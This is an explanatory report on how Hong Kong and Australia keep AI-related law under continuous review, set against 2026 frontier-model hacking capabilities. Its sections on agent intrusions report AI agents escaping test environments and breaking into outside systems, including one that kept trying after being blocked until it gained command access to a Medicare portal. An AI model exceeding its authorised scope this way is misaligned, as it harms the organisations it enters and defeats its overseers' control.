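# Continuous Legal Review of AI-Related Law and Its Response to Frontier-Model Risks

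## Continuous legal review and the AI models that prompted it

Continuous legal review is a standing or repeating process in which a government checks whether its existing laws still fit and proposes changes. One-off legislation, by contrast, has no built-in duty of review after it passes. That works well enough for subjects that change slowly, but AI changes quickly, and governments from Hong Kong to California have begun to keep the laws that affect it under some form of review.

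Events in 2026 severely tested these arrangements. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, became so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that one developer held its model back from general release. A few months later, news emerged that AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions in software with little or no human direction at each step, had got into outside organisations' systems during tests. Laws against hacking assume that the hacker is human, and a government with a working review process should notice and fix that mismatch early. Governments differ considerably in how far they have done so.

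### From bill to law, and back to review

British lawmaking is a well-documented example of the one-off path. A government first settles on a policy. It can then consult the public, for instance through a Green Paper, and show Parliament a draft of the bill, or proposed law, before introducing it, as the University of Bath's *What is a Bill?* explains. Any member of Parliament can introduce a bill, according to the government's guide *Legislative process*, but ministers introduce the bills that carry agreed government policy. In each House, a public bill must then go through first reading, second reading, committee stage, report stage and third reading, according to the Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament*. The two Houses settle their differences, and royal assent turns the bill into an act.

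Even then, the act may not yet be in effect. According to UK Parliament, it can come into force at once, after a set period, or only when a minister issues a commencement order. Some acts later receive post-legislative scrutiny, in which a legislature or independent body examines how a law has worked in practice, but many do not. If a defect shows up in an act's third year, correcting it has to wait until a minister has a reason and the parliamentary time to introduce a new bill, which starts again at first reading.

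Continuous review turns this linear process into a cycle. It begins with a survey, in which officials go through existing laws and note where AI affects them. The Hong Kong Government was at this stage on March 6, 2026, when its Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, convened a steering committee on setting up an inter-departmental working group to review the city's legislation. Such a survey could find, for example, that every offence in a computer-crime statute depends on what a person intended, so an intrusion by an AI agent that nobody directed might not be covered. Once officials have identified a gap like this, they can propose an amendment, ask a minister to make regulations, publish guidance, or leave the point to the courts. Whoever holds the necessary power makes the change. Later, on a fixed date or after some event, officials survey the law again, including whatever was changed last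 time.

A gap in the law can mean that a rule obstructs AI or that it is too weak to govern it. Hong Kong's group is tasked with supporting "wider application" of AI, so it looks for old rules that obstruct the technology. A review designed to find such obstacles may miss rules that are too weak, such as a hacking statute that does not cover an AI agent, because nobody asked its members to look for them.

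Official terms make it easy to confuse a report with a review that leads to action. The European Court of Auditors, in a report from the EU Publications Office, noted that the European Commission publishes retrospective studies of legislation under the titles evaluation, review, fitness check and report. The auditors grouped them all as "ex-post reviews", documents that take stock of some or all of an EU measure, with or without evaluating it. A document can meet that definition without leading to a proposal, and its findings affect the law only if someone acts on them.

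### Review clauses, sunset clauses, delegated legislation and soft law

A review clause obliges someone to evaluate a law by a set date or at set intervals. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets dates by which the Commission must re-examine parts of it. The *Enterprise and Regulatory Reform Act 2013* lets British ministers include such clauses in the regulations they make. These reviews can cover much more than compliance, since the act's explanatory notes state that a review may have to consider whether the law's objectives remain appropriate and whether some other method could achieve them.

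A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to UK Parliament's *Sunset clause*, legislators include one when they want the chance to decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period. Solicitors Journal's *The quiet expiry of Brexit's delegated powers* reports that British ministers' powers to amend laws inherited from EU membership expire under such a clause in 2026, which returns more of that work to Parliament.

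If officials neglect a review clause, the old law stays in force even if it fits badly. A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. The sunset clause therefore puts far more pressure on lawmakers to decide, but it also risks letting a sound law lapse because of an unrelated dispute.

Delegated legislation consists of binding rules, such as commencement orders, that a minister, an agency or the European Commission makes under a power in a statute. It is faster than passing a bill because a minister can sign a regulation without going through five stages in each of two Houses. Parliament gives up some control in return, as Hansard Society's *Delegated legislation* (2022) explains. Under the affirmative procedure, the House of Commons, and usually the House of Lords as well, must actively approve the rule. Under the most common form of the negative procedure, the minister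 signs the rule first and it stands unless either House rejects it within 40 days. Some statutes also grant what British lawyers call a Henry VIII power, which lets ministers amend or repeal acts of Parliament by regulation. A review that can use such a power can turn a finding into law quickly, but with little debate.

Soft law means government guidelines and codes that are not legally binding. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office, for instance, publishes a voluntary guideline on generative AI, which it updated in December 2025. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Hong Kong has no statute dedicated to AI and that its existing laws on data protection, intellectual property, discrimination and cybersecurity apply by default. Officials can revise a guideline at any time. A company that ignores it breaks the law only if one of those existing laws covers the same conduct.

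### Procedure, triggers and accountability

Countries' review systems differ partly in procedure, meaning who carries out the review and how a finding becomes binding law. For example, a committee of civil servants may identify a gap in the law but have no power to close it, while a minister with delegated power may be able to close it without a committee.

A trigger is what starts a review or a change of rules. It can be a date, a measured capability, an incident or a political decision, and each has a weakness. A date triggers action whether or not anything has happened, and a great deal can happen between dates. A capability trigger needs someone with the skill and access to measure the capability. An incident focuses attention and often leads to a rapid review, which is a short official inquiry due within weeks, but the damage may already have occurred. A political decision can come at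 any time or not at all.

Review systems differ in who is held accountable if nothing is done. A minister might have to explain a missed deadline to a legislature, or a court might be able to enforce the deadline, but in some systems nobody has to explain the inaction.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without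 catching the flaw. Anthropic expected other developers to reach similar capabilities before long, perhaps including some less interested in using them safely.

Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, which gave large technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By June 2, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, and the company was adding about 150 organisations. In October it moved the members into a broader programme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

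Anthropic presented the decision to hold Mythos back as its own. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) pointed out that the British government could test the model but depended on developers' goodwill. The EU had legal powers over models with systemic risks, but unlike makers of medicines and aircraft, developers did not need approval before release. Anthropic's decision also did not bind its competitors. Farrell noted that within two weeks of the Mythos announcement, OpenAI had announced a similarly capable model with a far less restrictive release. Farrell wanted future revisions of the AI Act to add an approval step.

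A company that describes its own product as too dangerous to sell has an interest in being believed, so outside tests of the model's capabilities matter. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, published results within six days of the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* begins with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden data. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. No model had completed any task at that level before April 2025.

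AISI's more demanding test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole sequence, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. Results were still improving when the model reached AISI's computing limit, so the figures probably understate what an attacker with more computing power could achieve with it.

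The test's findings were limited because the simulated network had no active defenders, lacked some security tools that real companies often use, and did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but made no claim about well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that in May AISI retested a newer version, which completed the corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial system in 3 of 10, so a rule based on the April result would have been out of date in about a month.

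Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence that June and reached a more mixed verdict. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes discovering a flaw from developing an exploit, which means working out how to take advantage of a known flaw. Anthropic's announcement did not distinguish between the two skills. Epoch AI found a real jump in exploit development. On an index of about fifteen benchmarks, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Some sceptics had judged the two models about equal, and Epoch AI attributed part of the disagreement to tests run on an early version of Mythos Preview.

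The evidence on discovery was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Mythos Preview may not explain the whole rise, because Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found only one low-severity flaw in curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thought the model's real advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were severe.

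This distinction matters for lawmakers. If older and more widely available models can already discover many flaws, restricting one new model will not keep those flaws secret. If the new models mainly shorten the time from a known flaw to a working attack, the more urgent legal question may be how fast organisations must repair their software. Epoch AI expected wide access to such models to force much faster patching. The partners in Project Glasswing also needed, for defence, the same ability that made the model dangerous, so a flat ban on models that can find exploitable flaws would have stopped their repairs as well.

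### Agents in other people's systems

Until the summer of 2026, worry about these models centred on people misusing them. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, and they had got out of the test environment. The company said it expected such incidents to become more common. A second company, Modal Labs, said OpenAI's agent had entered its systems too, as Fortune (2026) confirmed.

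OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, which showed that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23, identified all three cases the next day and notified the organisations on July 27. In August AISI disclosed an incident from its own testing, and warned in its *Incident Report* (2026) that capable agents may cause harm by exceeding their authorised scope even when nobody intends to misuse them. In September Australia announced that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health data portal in June, according to The Straits Times' *No report of rogue AI agents attacking S'pore government agencies*.

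The July and August disclosures all concerned tests run with some or all of the usual safeguards switched off, and they provide little evidence of how often an ordinary commercial product would behave this way. But they reveal a weakness in any system that reviews the law only after an incident, because an incident nobody knows about cannot trigger a review. Hugging Face noticed the intruder but could not identify it. Anthropic found its cases only because a competitor's announcement had prompted it to look, and two of the three organisations had not detected anything themselves.

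When Hugging Face's security staff tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, the models' safety filters blocked the work. The staff used an open-weight model instead, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI later gave the company access without the restrictive filters. Lawmakers who want to make such filters compulsory would have to decide who gets an exemption and how quickly.

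### A hacking law without a hacker

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the American hacking statute, is the clearest example of how AI strains a fixed law. Written with humans in mind, it makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime when a person acts intentionally, knowingly or with intent to defraud. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) observe in *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, that no court has yet decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion. Another firm, Mishcon de Reya, thinks the conduct reported in the Hugging Face case would probably be prohibited by the statute if a human had done it. The uncertainty arises because no individual directed it.

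Cohen and colleagues see a way to prosecute the company. One provision covers a person who intentionally gains unauthorised access and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. A prosecutor could argue that a developer is reckless if it disables the safeguards on a model built to exploit software and runs it with even a restricted link to the internet. They also cite *United States v. Morris*, in which an appeals court in 1991 upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program had spread across university, government and military computers without further direction from him.

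The argument is weak because recklessness in that provision applies to the damage, while the access itself must still be intentional. Morris released his program onto the network on purpose, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic meant their models to stay inside a test. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that a criminal case would succeed. In an AFP report that eNCA published as *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, he said that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Few developers would meet that description on the known facts.

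A civil claim looks more promising because the burden of proof is lower, but the standard of liability is disputed. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah told AFP that some people favour strict liability, under which a developer pays for any damage its escaped agent causes, however careful the developer was. Others favour a negligence standard, which depends on whether the developer could have foreseen the escape. Calo expected foreseeability to become much easier to prove after July, so the first company to face such a claim may be in a better position than later ones.

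Courts usually adapt a fixed statute to facts its drafters never imagined, and they might eventually settle these questions, but only if someone brings a case. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said the company would not take legal action for the time being, and two days later called for the law to be amended.

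## Hong Kong: departments checking more than 600 laws for gaps

Hong Kong's government has asked each policy bureau, the local equivalent of a ministry, to find where AI has made the laws in its field inadequate, without waiting for a court case to expose the gaps. By December 2, 2026, officials had done a preliminary check of more than 600 laws, and the government was still considering what to change.

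### From a promise to a count

The review stems from the September 2025 Policy Address, in which the Chief Executive, John Lee, promised that the Department of Justice would form an inter-departmental working group to co-ordinate it. The Secretary for Justice, Paul Lam, explained why a month later, in remarks the Hong Kong Government published as *Speech by SJ at High-Level Forum on Generative AI Governance*. He said the judiciary, the Digital Policy Office and the universities had each issued their own guidelines, which might come to contradict one another. He listed five problems: copyright, false output, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), cheating by students, and harm to children. The list, which he called incomplete, did not include hacking.

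The group started late. In December 2025 Lam said he would set it up by the end of the year (蔡, 2025, *法律科技节聚焦法律科技AI融合发展*). The steering committee that supervises it did not meet until March 6, 2026, and that meeting was still to prepare for formally establishing the group (Sing Tao Headline, 2026, *政府設跨部門小組 檢視更廣泛應用AI所需法律配套*). No law had set the date, so nobody was required to account for the delay.

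According to the Hong Kong Government's *SJ convenes Steering Committee meeting on establishment of Inter-Departmental Working Group*, each bureau first reviews its own laws, while the Department of Justice keeps the bureaux focused. After this preliminary study, the department co-ordinates work on problems that involve more than one bureau. Sing Tao Headline reported that the department will also help to make or amend laws where necessary.

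Lam's instructions go beyond the "wider application" of AI in the group's name and, at least on paper, require the bureaux to look for rules that are too weak. In March he told them to look for loopholes and deficiencies, and in June he said they should consider whether existing laws were adequate and whether there was "any lacuna in the law", according to RTHK's *Work to improve HK's legal system will continue* (2026).

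Lam gave the figure of 600 in a speech at a forum on December 2, according to Jiemian's *港府：正考虑完善AI相关法律法规，已初步检视超600条现行法例* (2026). Hong Kong numbers its ordinances, or acts, by chapter, and the main series has reached the 650s. If Lam was counting whole ordinances, the bureaux have checked most of the main statute book in nine months. If he was also counting the regulations made under them, which are far more numerous, they have checked a much smaller share of the total. It is also unclear how thorough a preliminary check is. A lawyer may have read each law carefully, or an official may have decided from the title that AI was irrelevant.

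### What ministers told legislators

Members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council asked about the review repeatedly in 2026. According to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ6*, Lillian Cheong, the acting technology secretary, told them on March 18 that the group was "actively gearing up" and that the government had not decided whether any individual issue needed legislation. A week later, a legislator asked about chatbots that had allegedly encouraged users overseas to kill themselves. The technology secretary, Sun Dong, replied that the bureaux would consider both specific legislation and administrative measures, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ13*. He added that most existing laws already applied online.

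Sun gave much the same account of the review on April 22, in reply to a question about AI agents, and on June 3, in reply to one about robots. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ4* says that by June the group was "striving to complete the preliminary review as soon as possible". On July 15 he said the working group would next use the bureaux's preliminary studies to carry out more specific reviews. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, which contains that reply, does not list the laws, report any findings or give a date.

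Seventy-seven legislators had a chance to question Lam on June 10, when they met officials from six bureaux and five departments to discuss AI. A reporter asked Lam afterwards whether the government would produce a framework within its current term. He said it would review the relevant civil, intellectual property and criminal laws in full, but gave no date, according to the Hong Kong Department of Justice's *律政司司长出席立法会前厅交流会后会见传媒谈话内容*.

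The government does not appear to have published a list, findings or a timetable since then either. The main public evidence of progress is a single number in a speech. Nobody outside the government can tell which laws the bureaux found gaps in, or whether different bureaux applied the same standard.

The legislator Michelle Tang asked how many blackmail cases involved deepfakes. Sun replied in July that police had received 2,143 blackmail reports between January 2025 and May 2026 but did not record how many involved AI, because they regard it as a tool and not as a category of crime. That is reasonable in criminal law, since blackmail carries up to 14 years in prison whatever tool is used, but it leaves the review without an obvious way to judge which gaps do the most harm.

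### The seven actions

Lee's next Policy Address, on September 16, 2026, put the legal review inside a wider strategy for governing AI risks. The Standard's *Policy Address 2026* (2026) set out its seven actions:

| Action | Who does the work | What they plan to do |
|---|---|---|
| Combat crime that uses AI | Law Reform Commission's cybercrime sub-committee | Review existing law and consult the public on deepfake pornography and online fraud |
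| Protect minors | A task force under the Department of Justice's working group | Review the risks of social media and consider legislation or administrative measures |
| Assess ethical risks in the market | Innovation, Technology and Industry Bureau | Run a pilot in which bidders for public-facing AI projects declare that they meet safety and ethics rules |
| Keep AI use in industry safe | Digital Policy Office and financial regulators | Promote guidelines, accreditation and risk controls for each sector |
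| Settle liability for accidents caused by AI products | The Department of Justice's working group | Review existing law and consider legislation, regulation or soft law |
| Manage AI agents | The government, after a Digital Policy Office pilot | Issue safety guidelines for society at large in 2027 |
| Study the effect on jobs | Labour and Welfare Bureau | Publish an updated forecast of the labour market |

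Most of these actions do not require new law. The government's news report *人工智能發展與治理並重* (2026) says Lam described his department's role as relatively important in the three on crime, minors and liability. The task force on minors will look at children's interactions with AI as well as their use of social media. In his December speech, Lam was still saying that his department would set up a dedicated group on minors and product liability.

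The Law Reform Commission, which Lam chairs, handles most of the review of criminal law. It can recommend changes but cannot enact them. Its cybercrime sub-committee separates cyber-dependent crimes, such as hacking, which can only be committed with computers, from cyber-enabled crimes, which are older offences, such as fraud, that computers make easier. The commission published its report on cyber-dependent crimes in January 2026, two months before the steering committee met. The sub-committee is now studying cyber-enabled crimes, which may include deepfakes.

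This arrangement spares the working group from repeating work that specialists have already begun. It also lets a bureau mark a problem as the commission's and move on, though the commission works to its own timetable.

On November 20, Chief Secretary Chan Kwok-ki, the most senior official after Lee, convened the first meeting of a new working group on AI risk governance. The group reviewed the work plans for all seven actions and will meet regularly to check that departments carry them out, according to *AI risk working group convenes*. Unlike Lam's group, which examines the law, it supervises the whole strategy, including the parts that need no legislation. A bureau that falls behind may now have to explain the delay to the Chief Secretary. The public will learn of this only if the government announces it, and the announcement of the first meeting gave no deadlines.

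### A deepfake offence and a robot accident

A possible gap in the law is the use of AI to make pornographic images that the maker never releases. In his October 2025 speech, Lam mentioned a complaint that a law student had used AI to create more than 700 pornographic images of classmates. Cheong told legislators in March that existing ordinances cover the release of indecent photos whether or not AI made them. She referred the question of using AI to produce them to the Law Reform Commission.

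Officials knew about this problem before the review began, but they have given different accounts of who is dealing with it. In June Lam said the Security Bureau was examining the law and that legislation would follow at a suitable time. In September Lee said the Department of Justice had given the job to the Law Reform Commission, according to The Standard's *John Lee outlines plan to regulate AI risks while promoting tech adoption* (2026). Both accounts may be true, since the bureau would need to turn any recommendation into a bill.

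The next step is a public consultation, which the cybercrime sub-committee has promised "in due course". The commission would then have to publish a final report, and the government would decide which recommendations to accept and put a bill before the Legislative Council. In the first half of the cybercrime project, the sub-committee consulted the public on hacking and related crimes in July 2022, and the commission's report came three and a half years later. At that pace, a consultation in early 2027 would lead to a report in the middle of 2030. A narrow offence aimed at deepfake pornography could go faster if the government decided to separate it from the rest.

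Hong Kong can legislate quickly when a suitable power already exists. The day before Lam met the legislators in June, the government made new subsidiary legislation on national security under a procedure that has the legislature examine a rule only after it is made. That procedure is of little use for deepfakes unless an existing ordinance gives someone the power to create a deepfake offence. Lee said the authorities would meanwhile use existing laws to demand the removal of fraudulent websites and recordings.

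Hong Kong has no law specifically about robots to settle who is liable if a delivery robot injures a pedestrian. It has rules for small drones and for trials of autonomous vehicles, and Sun told legislators in June that many other laws are not tied to a particular technology and so also apply to robots. William Wong, the legislator who had raised the subject, wanted developers to keep records of their systems' decisions and failures for at least six months so that investigators could reconstruct an accident. Sun did not commit the government to that. Li (2026), in *Hong Kong won't rush embodied AI laws, cites existing rules*, contrasted Sun's answer with the approach of the mainland city of Hangzhou, which had introduced a law on AI in robots and other machines in May.

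The working group will decide what to recommend on liability without a separate study by the Law Reform Commission. This could be quicker, but the result may be weaker because the September strategy allows the group to settle for codes of practice and guidelines. A code can describe careful design for manufacturers, and a court might take it into account, but it cannot by itself give the injured pedestrian a right to compensation.

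### Hacking and the critical infrastructure law

There is little sign that the review covers models that can find and exploit software flaws. The closest any minister came was on April 22, two weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when Sun answered a question from Tang about an AI agent nicknamed "lobster". The agent had become a craze on the mainland, where regulators had warned that it could expose its users to cyberattacks. Sun acknowledged risks including excessive privileges, data leaks and system intrusions, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ19*.

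His remedy was guidance from the Digital Policy Office, which had advised departments not to install such agents on computers connected to the government's internal network and had told users to isolate the environment in which an agent runs. The review could still consider a new law. The guidance is sensible for someone who installs a badly configured agent, but it does nothing about an agent that breaks in from outside. The guidelines due in 2027 may have the same limit if they are also addressed to people who use agents.

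The Digital Policy Office (2026) told a forum in April that Hong Kong had recorded 15,877 cybersecurity incidents in 2025, 27% more than the year before, and that attacks had become more automated and targeted. In the same speech, the office rejected strict, uniform regulation in favour of a flexible, risk-based framework. 郭 (2026) reported in *前廳交流會｜林定國：正研深偽技術並適時立法 保障市民權益* that cybersecurity law was on the agenda of the June meeting with legislators. But when Lam spoke to the press afterwards, he talked about deepfakes, copyright, accidents and young people.

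Hong Kong's hacking law also depends on intent. Section 161 of the Crimes Ordinance makes it an offence to access a computer with intent to commit an offence or for certain dishonest purposes, so it has the same weakness as the American statute when nobody directed the intruding agent. The Law Reform Commission's January report covers these crimes, so the government already had recommendations when the agents' intrusions became public in July. But Sun told legislators that month that the government wanted to formulate "more comprehensive legislation", given that the sub-committee was still studying other aspects of cybercrime. Reform of the hacking offences appears to be waiting, at least in part, for a study of fraud and deepfakes.

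The Protection of Critical Infrastructures (Computer Systems) Ordinance (Cap. 653) took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to operators that the authorities designate in eight sectors, including energy, banking, transport, health care and telecommunications. These operators must assess the security risks to their critical computer systems every year and arrange an audit every two years. They must also report a serious incident within 12 hours of becoming aware of it. An operator that fails in these duties can be fined up to HK$5 million.

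Cap. 653 avoids the question of intent because its duties fall on the defender. A power company must protect its systems and report a break-in whether the intruder was a criminal gang or a stray AI agent. For the same reason, the ordinance does not cover the companies that build, test or release the models. It also does not cover the many businesses outside the designated list, which probably run most of the small, weakly defended systems that AISI judged Mythos Preview able to attack. A yearly risk assessment is also slow, given that AISI's results changed markedly between April and May. Officials can issue and revise codes of practice under the ordinance without a new bill, so they could ask for faster repairs.

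Hacking with frontier AI has been left to Cap. 653 because the ordinance was already in place and the review focused on other issues. No minister seems to have announced this as a policy.

### A survey without a deadline

When a government checks its whole statute book, a transport or health official reading the rules of her own field may find a problem that no drafter of a general AI law would have thought of. A government that writes a single AI law has to guess in advance where the problems will be. A common review also gives the Department of Justice a chance to stop two bureaux from writing conflicting rules. Members of the Legislative Council had asked for something like this, and the Council's *Background brief on the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) records their view that Hong Kong should identify regulatory gaps proactively.

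The method is less good at finding duties that no law yet imposes. For example, no ordinance requires developers to report when an agent escapes from a test. That omission will not show up as a fault in any one ordinance, and there may be no bureau that considers it its responsibility. Someone at the centre would have to look for missing duties, and the public descriptions of the review do not assign that task to anyone.

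The more serious objection is that the review has no statutory deadline and the departments need not publish anything. Taiwan has set a legal deadline for a similar survey. Hong Kong's ministers might reply that AI changes too fast for a fixed date to mean much, or that a list of loopholes would help criminals. The second argument has some merit for hacking offences but very little for copyright or accident liability, and neither argument justifies withholding a timetable.

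The same department has recently shown that setting a target date can help. On November 27, 2026, the government finished adapting colonial-era laws to Hong Kong's status as a Chinese region. *Adaptation of laws completed* (2026) reports that the government had aimed to finish by the end of its current term and was seven months early. Officials examined 185 pieces of legislation in detail and dealt with the simpler ones first. They introduced one omnibus bill each year from 2024, so anyone could follow their progress by reading the bills.

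The comparison makes the earlier adaptation of colonial laws look slightly better than it was. Officials adapting a law knew what the result had to conform to, while those reviewing a law for AI must first decide what they want it to achieve. The adaptation was also not finished until 29 years after the handover. Courts could apply the old wording in the meantime because rules of interpretation let them read it in the new way. Ministers now describe existing laws as applying to AI by default, which could similarly reduce the pressure to finish the review.

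Still, the government could adopt the yearly omnibus bill. This would let the bureaux fix simple defects as they found them, without waiting for the hardest questions to be settled, and would make the review recur. So far officials have described a single pass through the laws, followed by closer study of the problems found, and have not committed to a second pass once the models have changed again. Lee's current term ends on June 30, 2027, and no law obliges the next government to continue the review.

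## Australia: ongoing review, then a rapid review after an AI agent's intrusion

Australia made continuous review its official approach to AI in December 2025, instead of passing a dedicated AI law. Within a year, after an OpenAI agent broke into a government health portal, the government announced that it would legislate for frontier models. By early December 2026, it did not appear to have published a draft bill setting out the planned duties for AI companies.

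### Existing laws instead of mandatory guardrails

In 2024 Australia seemed to be heading towards a single AI law. The government had published a paper proposing mandatory safety duties, or "guardrails", for AI in high-risk settings. A Senate committee then recommended a law covering high-risk uses of AI across the economy, in line with one of the paper's options. The committee wanted the law to name general-purpose models among those uses, according to ArtsHub's *Beacon of hope as Senate releases final report to stop AI theft*.

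The Australian Government's *National AI Plan* (2025), released on December 2, 2025, dropped the guardrails and relied instead on laws that apply regardless of the technology, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and workplace safety, as IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported. The plan's chapter on risk, the Australian Government's *Keep Australians safe*, describes these laws as "continuously adapted to emerging risks".

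The Australian Government (2026) replied to the Senate committee in March 2026, more than a year after the committee had reported, and promised "ongoing review and adaptation of laws". It answered the recommendations by theme and did not say outright whether it accepted the call for a dedicated law.

Under the plan, each regulator looks for harm from AI in its own field and reports any gaps in the law to a new body, the Australian AI Safety Institute. The institute also tests frontier models and shares its findings with ministers and regulators. The government gave it A$29.8 million for its first four years and said that it "will not be a regulator". It can therefore only give advice about gaps in the law, and a minister has to decide whether to act. The plan sets no date for the regulators' reports and does not require the institute to publish them.

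Hong Kong's bureaux had to go through their laws whether or not anything had gone wrong. Australian regulators report gaps as they come across them, which takes less work but depends on somebody noticing. This approach suits risks within one regulator's field better than risks that affect many industries. A medical regulator is likely to notice when software that reads X-rays does not fit its rules, but no single regulator is responsible for a model that can break into computers in every industry.

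Greg Sadler had made this objection before the plan came out. He was the lead author of a study that asked 64 experts in AI and public policy to assess Australian law against five threats from AI. EINPresswire's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025) says that the vast majority found current laws inadequate for all five. Their top priority was models that give people dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Sadler accepted that existing regulators should handle AI in medical devices and aviation, but objected that nobody was in charge of general-purpose models. A survey of experts cannot establish how a court would rule, but he was right that no regulator had responsibility for these models, and the plan published that December did not assign it to one.

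Other academics disagreed about the plan. Niloufer Selvadurai of Macquarie Law School welcomed its approach of looking for gaps, because AI has so many different uses. Rebecca Johnson, an AI ethicist at the University of Sydney, told IDM that it was like regulating drones with road rules, since AI agents carry out tasks and do not just produce text. Researchers at the ADM+S Centre, which studies automated decision-making, objected in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety* that the government itself had identified the difficulties of applying existing laws to AI years earlier, and that those difficulties remained.

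### What the policy had produced by mid-2026

By the middle of 2026, the policy had led to many reviews but very little new law. The Treasury found that consumer law protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other consumers, and suggested minor clarifications. The health department finished reviewing AI in healthcare, and the medical regulator finished reviewing software in medical devices. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on copyright, including licensing and cheaper ways to enforce it. It was also drafting rules for automated decisions by government agencies. The government had promised these rules after the Robodebt scandal, in which an automated system wrongly claimed debts from people on welfare.

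Most of the binding changes predate the plan. Parliament amended the Criminal Code in August 2024 to make clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers images made with AI. A 2024 privacy law that takes effect on December 10, 2026 will require organisations to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in largely automated decisions.

In July 2026 the government's priorities for AI safety law included consumer protection, privacy, workplace safety, automated decisions and a digital duty of care, which would make technology companies responsible for preventing harm to their users (Carolino, 2026, *Australia lists consumer protection and a digital duty of care*). None of these priorities is mainly about hacking.

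The clearest response to models that can exploit software flaws came through the security rules for federal bodies, which officials can change without a bill. The Protective Security Policy Framework's *Policy Advisory* warned of a "vulnerability storm", in which frontier AI makes old systems and poor security habits more dangerous. It told agencies to fix the basics. According to the advisory, as quoted in iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, agencies did not need the most advanced models to protect themselves. The advice was sensible and quick to issue, but like Hong Kong's critical infrastructure law, it applied only to the defenders.

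### The intrusion, and 144 days to a set of recommendations

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with figures on Australia's public health insurance. The site blocked the agent several times before it found a way in, according to cash.ch's *Australien nimmt KI-Entwickler stärker in die Pflicht*.

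OpenAI later explained that the model had found a way to run commands on the server through the public page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had an ordinary research task, whereas OpenAI had been testing its models' ability to hack in the Hugging Face incident. This makes the Medicare incident more worrying as a sign of how agents behave. It would also make a prosecution harder, because nobody had told the agent to break into anything.

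| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal | |
| August 12 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI e-mails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| September 24 | The government sets up a rapid review | 14 |
| November 10 | The government publishes 18 recommendations and accepts them all | 47 |

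The Australian government did not know about the intrusion for the first 83 of the 144 days, until OpenAI reported it. The government then took 61 days to set up a review and accept its recommendations. OpenAI found the incident while going back over billions of test and training runs, which may explain the first 54 days. The other 29 days, between finding the incident and e-mailing the government, are harder to explain.

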